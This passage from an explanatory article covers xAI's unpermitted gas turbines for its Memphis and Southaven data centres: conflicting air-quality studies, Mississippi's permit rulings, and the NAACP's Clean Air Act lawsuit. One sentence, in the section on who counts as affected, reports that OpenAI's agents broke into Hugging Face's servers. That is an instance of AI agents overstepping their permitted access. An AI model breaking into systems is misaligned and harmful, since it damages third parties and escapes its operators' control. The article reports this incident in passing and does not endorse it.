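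MLK50 (2025), a local news site, criticised the test partly over the wind direction, and noted that the city had called the results both "definitive and reassuring" and "only a snapshot in time". *Air quality tests around xAI's Memphis data center raise questions* (De Chant, 2025) reports that the Southern Environmental Law Center objected to the test leaving out ozone. Ozone forms in the air from nitrogen oxides and other chemicals, often some distance from their source, so a day's reading would have shown little about xAI's share of it. Still, ozone in the area already exceeds the federal standard, according to the NAACP, and the turbines emit nitrogen oxides.

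Other researchers used satellites or computer models:

| Study | Who requested or released it | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air samples, June 2025 | City of Memphis | Ten pollutants at three sites over two days | No dangerous levels |
| University of Tennessee, Knoxville, 2025 | TIME magazine | Nitrogen dioxide by satellite, before and after June 2024 | Average up 3%; peaks around the data centre up 79% |
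| University of Memphis | The researchers themselves | A model of the turbines' pollution, and fine particles by satellite before and after September 1, 2024 | No significant change in fine particles |
| Empower Analytics, February 2026 | Southern Environmental Law Center | A model of fine particles from 41 turbines planned in Mississippi | Tens of millions of dollars in health damage |

These results don't necessarily conflict. By the NAACP's estimates, xAI's turbines in Mississippi could emit more than nine times as much nitrogen oxides as fine particles, so turbines like these might well raise nitrogen dioxide without a detectable change in fine particles. Pollution could also peak sharply while its average rises only slightly, and a two-day test could easily miss the peaks. But the before-and-after comparison requested by TIME can't separate xAI's pollution from that of the nearby factories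 and gas power plant, and a satellite doesn't measure the air people breathe at street level.

The University of Memphis work had a different weakness. The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality* reports that Professor Chunrong Jia's reassuring conclusion held only if xAI's claims about its turbines were accurate. The city's samples later gave his model some support. In *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, carried by AM 920 The Answer, the researchers say that the model's predictions closely matched the measured levels of four pollutants, but that the laboratory's methods couldn't detect traces of several others, including benzene. A year of continuous readings beside the turbines would be more conclusive than any of these studies.

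Under the federal Clean Air Act, a plant like this needs a permit if it could emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year, even if the air nearby is clean. The legal dispute therefore doesn't depend on which study is right, and the number and type of turbines matter more than the air samples.

### Across the state line

On July 16, 2025, the day of the appeal in Memphis, an xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech bought the site of a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. xAI wanted to use the site to power a second data centre, Colossus 2, in the Memphis neighbourhood of Whitehaven. It had announced Colossus 2 in March, so it was probably looking for a site regardless of the appeal, but the purchase also gave it a different regulator.

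That month, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI it would need no air permit for turbines that stayed on trailers for less than a year, because they were "mobile" and "temporary". The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) quotes federal rules that seem to contradict this. They treat a turbine as stationary if it doesn't propel itself or move while working, even if it is mounted on a vehicle. The complaint also cites concrete pads, transformers and gas lines as signs that xAI planned to stay.

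In Southaven, the regulator had accurate numbers but didn't publicise them, whereas in Memphis outsiders had shown that an official's number was wrong. xAI's consultants told the Southaven regulator by email that there were 18 turbines on site, and aerial photographs from October 31 showed the same number, with at least nine running. By December 18, the consultants expected 27. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center, the public had no sign of the plant until November, when neighbours complained about the noise.

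In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency revised its standards for turbines and stated that even portable or temporary ones need permits, according to the law firm. Nearly two weeks later, journalists from the news organisation Floodlight filmed the Southaven turbines with a thermal drone and found unpermitted ones still running (*A different set of rules*).

xAI also applied for a permit for a permanent plant with 41 turbines. At the state's hearing in February, nobody spoke in favour, and the state approved the plant three weeks later. Meanwhile the temporary plant kept growing. In July 2026, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* used a public records request to show that xAI had installed 59 unpermitted turbines for Colossus 2. The company had publicly acknowledged 27, although that figure was from January and some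 of the others may have arrived later. By October there were 69 in Southaven.

The state agency has been stricter about water permits. In July 2026, it found that MZX Tech had started building data centre facilities in Southaven without water pollution permits, and in August it notified the company that the violations would carry the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day. The company told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*.

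### A right to sue

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens enforce some of its rules in court if officials don't. The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14, 2026, with lawyers from the Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice, another nonprofit. They estimated that 27 turbines could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold for a permit. They asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI obtained permits, to require better pollution controls and to impose fines.

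In June, the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. It argued that the power to enforce federal law belongs to the executive branch, and that shutting off the turbines would threaten national security because the military uses Grok. The department's position was hard to reconcile with the one that another federal agency, the Environmental Protection Agency, had taken in January.

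Judge Debra Brown let the department join on October 19 but ruled that it could not dismiss the case. She wrote that Congress meant to let people sue even when federal and state governments decline to enforce the Act (Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026)). On October 30, she also denied xAI's request to dismiss the case. She rejected its arguments that the turbines were mobile, that the NAACP had no standing and that citizen suits are unconstitutional (The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026)).

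The rulings let the case continue but didn't settle whether xAI is liable. When the second ruling came out, Brown had not yet decided whether to stop the turbines in the meantime. The Mississippi regulator said the second ruling didn't bind it. On November 30, the federal government asked for permission to appeal the refusal to dismiss (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). If the government wins, it could presumably end any suit of this kind that it disliked, and residents would again depend on the officials who had chosen not to act.

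Without the right to sue, the residents would have had little leverage. Regulators granted both permits despite public opposition at the hearings, whereas a threat of legal action coincided with the removal of 20 turbines. But lawsuits are slow. Six months after the NAACP sued over 27 turbines in Southaven, xAI had 69 there, and the state had let some of them stay five months past the original one-year limit. According to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026), xAI now says it will remove them all by July 2027, when the permanent plant should be able to replace them.

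Fines alone are unlikely to worry the company. The maximum is $124,426 per day, which comes to about $57 million for one continuous violation from August 1, 2025, when the first turbines arrived, to the ruling of October 30, 2026. That is less than 0.3% of the $20 billion xAI has said it will invest in Southaven. An order to switch off the turbines would cost xAI much more.

### The company's and the city's case

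xAI says it has invested billions of dollars in Memphis, pays millions in local taxes and has created hundreds of jobs. The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company* adds that it was spending $35 million on the substation and $80 million on a water recycling plant to support the local utility. xAI also promised equipment to reduce the turbines' emissions. In Southaven, however, only the 14 smaller turbines of the first 27 had the catalytic systems that remove most nitrogen oxides, according to the NAACP's complaint. The other 13 used water injection.

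xAI can also say, with some justice, that it asked the Mississippi regulator before installing anything and was told it needed no permit. Brown acknowledged that xAI had been told this, but said the regulator's reading didn't bind the court. It seems harsh to fine a company for following official advice, but xAI's neighbours had no part in that exchange, and the company kept adding turbines after the federal agency contradicted the advice.

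In August 2025, after campaigning by local groups, the Memphis City Council set aside 25% of the tax revenue from xAI for the communities closest to its facilities. The money compensates some of the people who live with the pollution, though presumably not those in Mississippi. It also gives the neighbourhoods a financial interest in the data centres, so a residents' group that depended on this money would have a reason to be lenient with xAI.

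### Who counts as affected

The NAACP had to show that the plant harmed its own members. Its complaint describes a nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines and wears earplugs at night, a couple five and a half miles away who use their garden less and invite family over less often, and a retired man who fears that the fumes will worsen his health problems. None of them had to prove that the turbines made them ill. xAI objected that the NAACP couldn't show a direct personal injury, but the judge let the case proceed.

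People who might be harmed by the models trained in the data centres could hardly bring a similar case. If a future version of Grok helped someone carry out a cyberattack, the victims could be anywhere, and nobody knows today who they would be. Some people may already be affected. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* quotes a Pentagon official saying that the military uses versions of Grok for "targeting" and "intelligence", and the government has acknowledged using Grok in operations in Iran. People near those targets could suffer far worse harm than anyone in Southaven, but they have no claim under a law about air permits.

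Brown wrote that the government's national security concerns were not relevant to the case. This helped the NAACP, because Grok's usefulness couldn't excuse the lack of a permit, but by the same logic Grok's dangers couldn't count against xAI. Even if the NAACP won completely, xAI could still train the same models with electricity from permitted turbines.

It is also hard to say who should speak for people whom AI might harm later. The NAACP has more than 140 members in DeSoto County, where Southaven is, and over 2,500 in the county that includes Memphis. These members chose to join and can leave if they think it represents them badly. AI companies, governments and safety campaigners can all claim to speak for the future victims of an AI model, but those victims haven't chosen them and can't correct them.

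The answer is easier when AI has already harmed someone. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face could speak for itself and had its own evidence.

### National lawyers and local priorities

Residents could hardly have paid for two years of flights, studies and court cases themselves. The money came through national and regional organisations that have their own donors. Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* discloses that Earthjustice has received funding from Bloomberg Philanthropies. There is no sign that this donor chose the case or its arguments. However, the residents have no contract that would keep the lawyers working if the money ran out.

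There isn't much evidence that the national organisations have pushed local people aside. The Southern Environmental Law Center wrote its first letter to the health department on behalf of Memphis Community Against Pollution and two other groups, and the Mississippi permit appeal included another group, the Safe and Sound Coalition. In Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*, the president of the NAACP's DeSoto County branch asks for strict guidelines and says he wants "the truth out". His comments are on the website of the lawyers running the case, so they aren't evidence of what residents who disagree with the case think.

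A lawsuit can still narrow the agenda, because lawyers have to build it around claims they can win. The Clean Air Act covers emissions, but the first complaints in Southaven were about noise. Some residents have brought a separate suit for public nuisance, negligence and emotional distress. They told the court in August that the case was about ordinary people's right to live peacefully in their homes, according to MLex's *Mississippi residents' defends US claims over xAI data center plant* (2026).

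Memphis had industrial pollution long before xAI arrived. KeShaun Pearson, director of Memphis Community Against Pollution, said in a Southern Environmental Law Center press release (2025) that local communities had put up with more than their fair share of it for decades. Even if every xAI turbine had a permit and the best available controls, residents would still be living beside the older factories.
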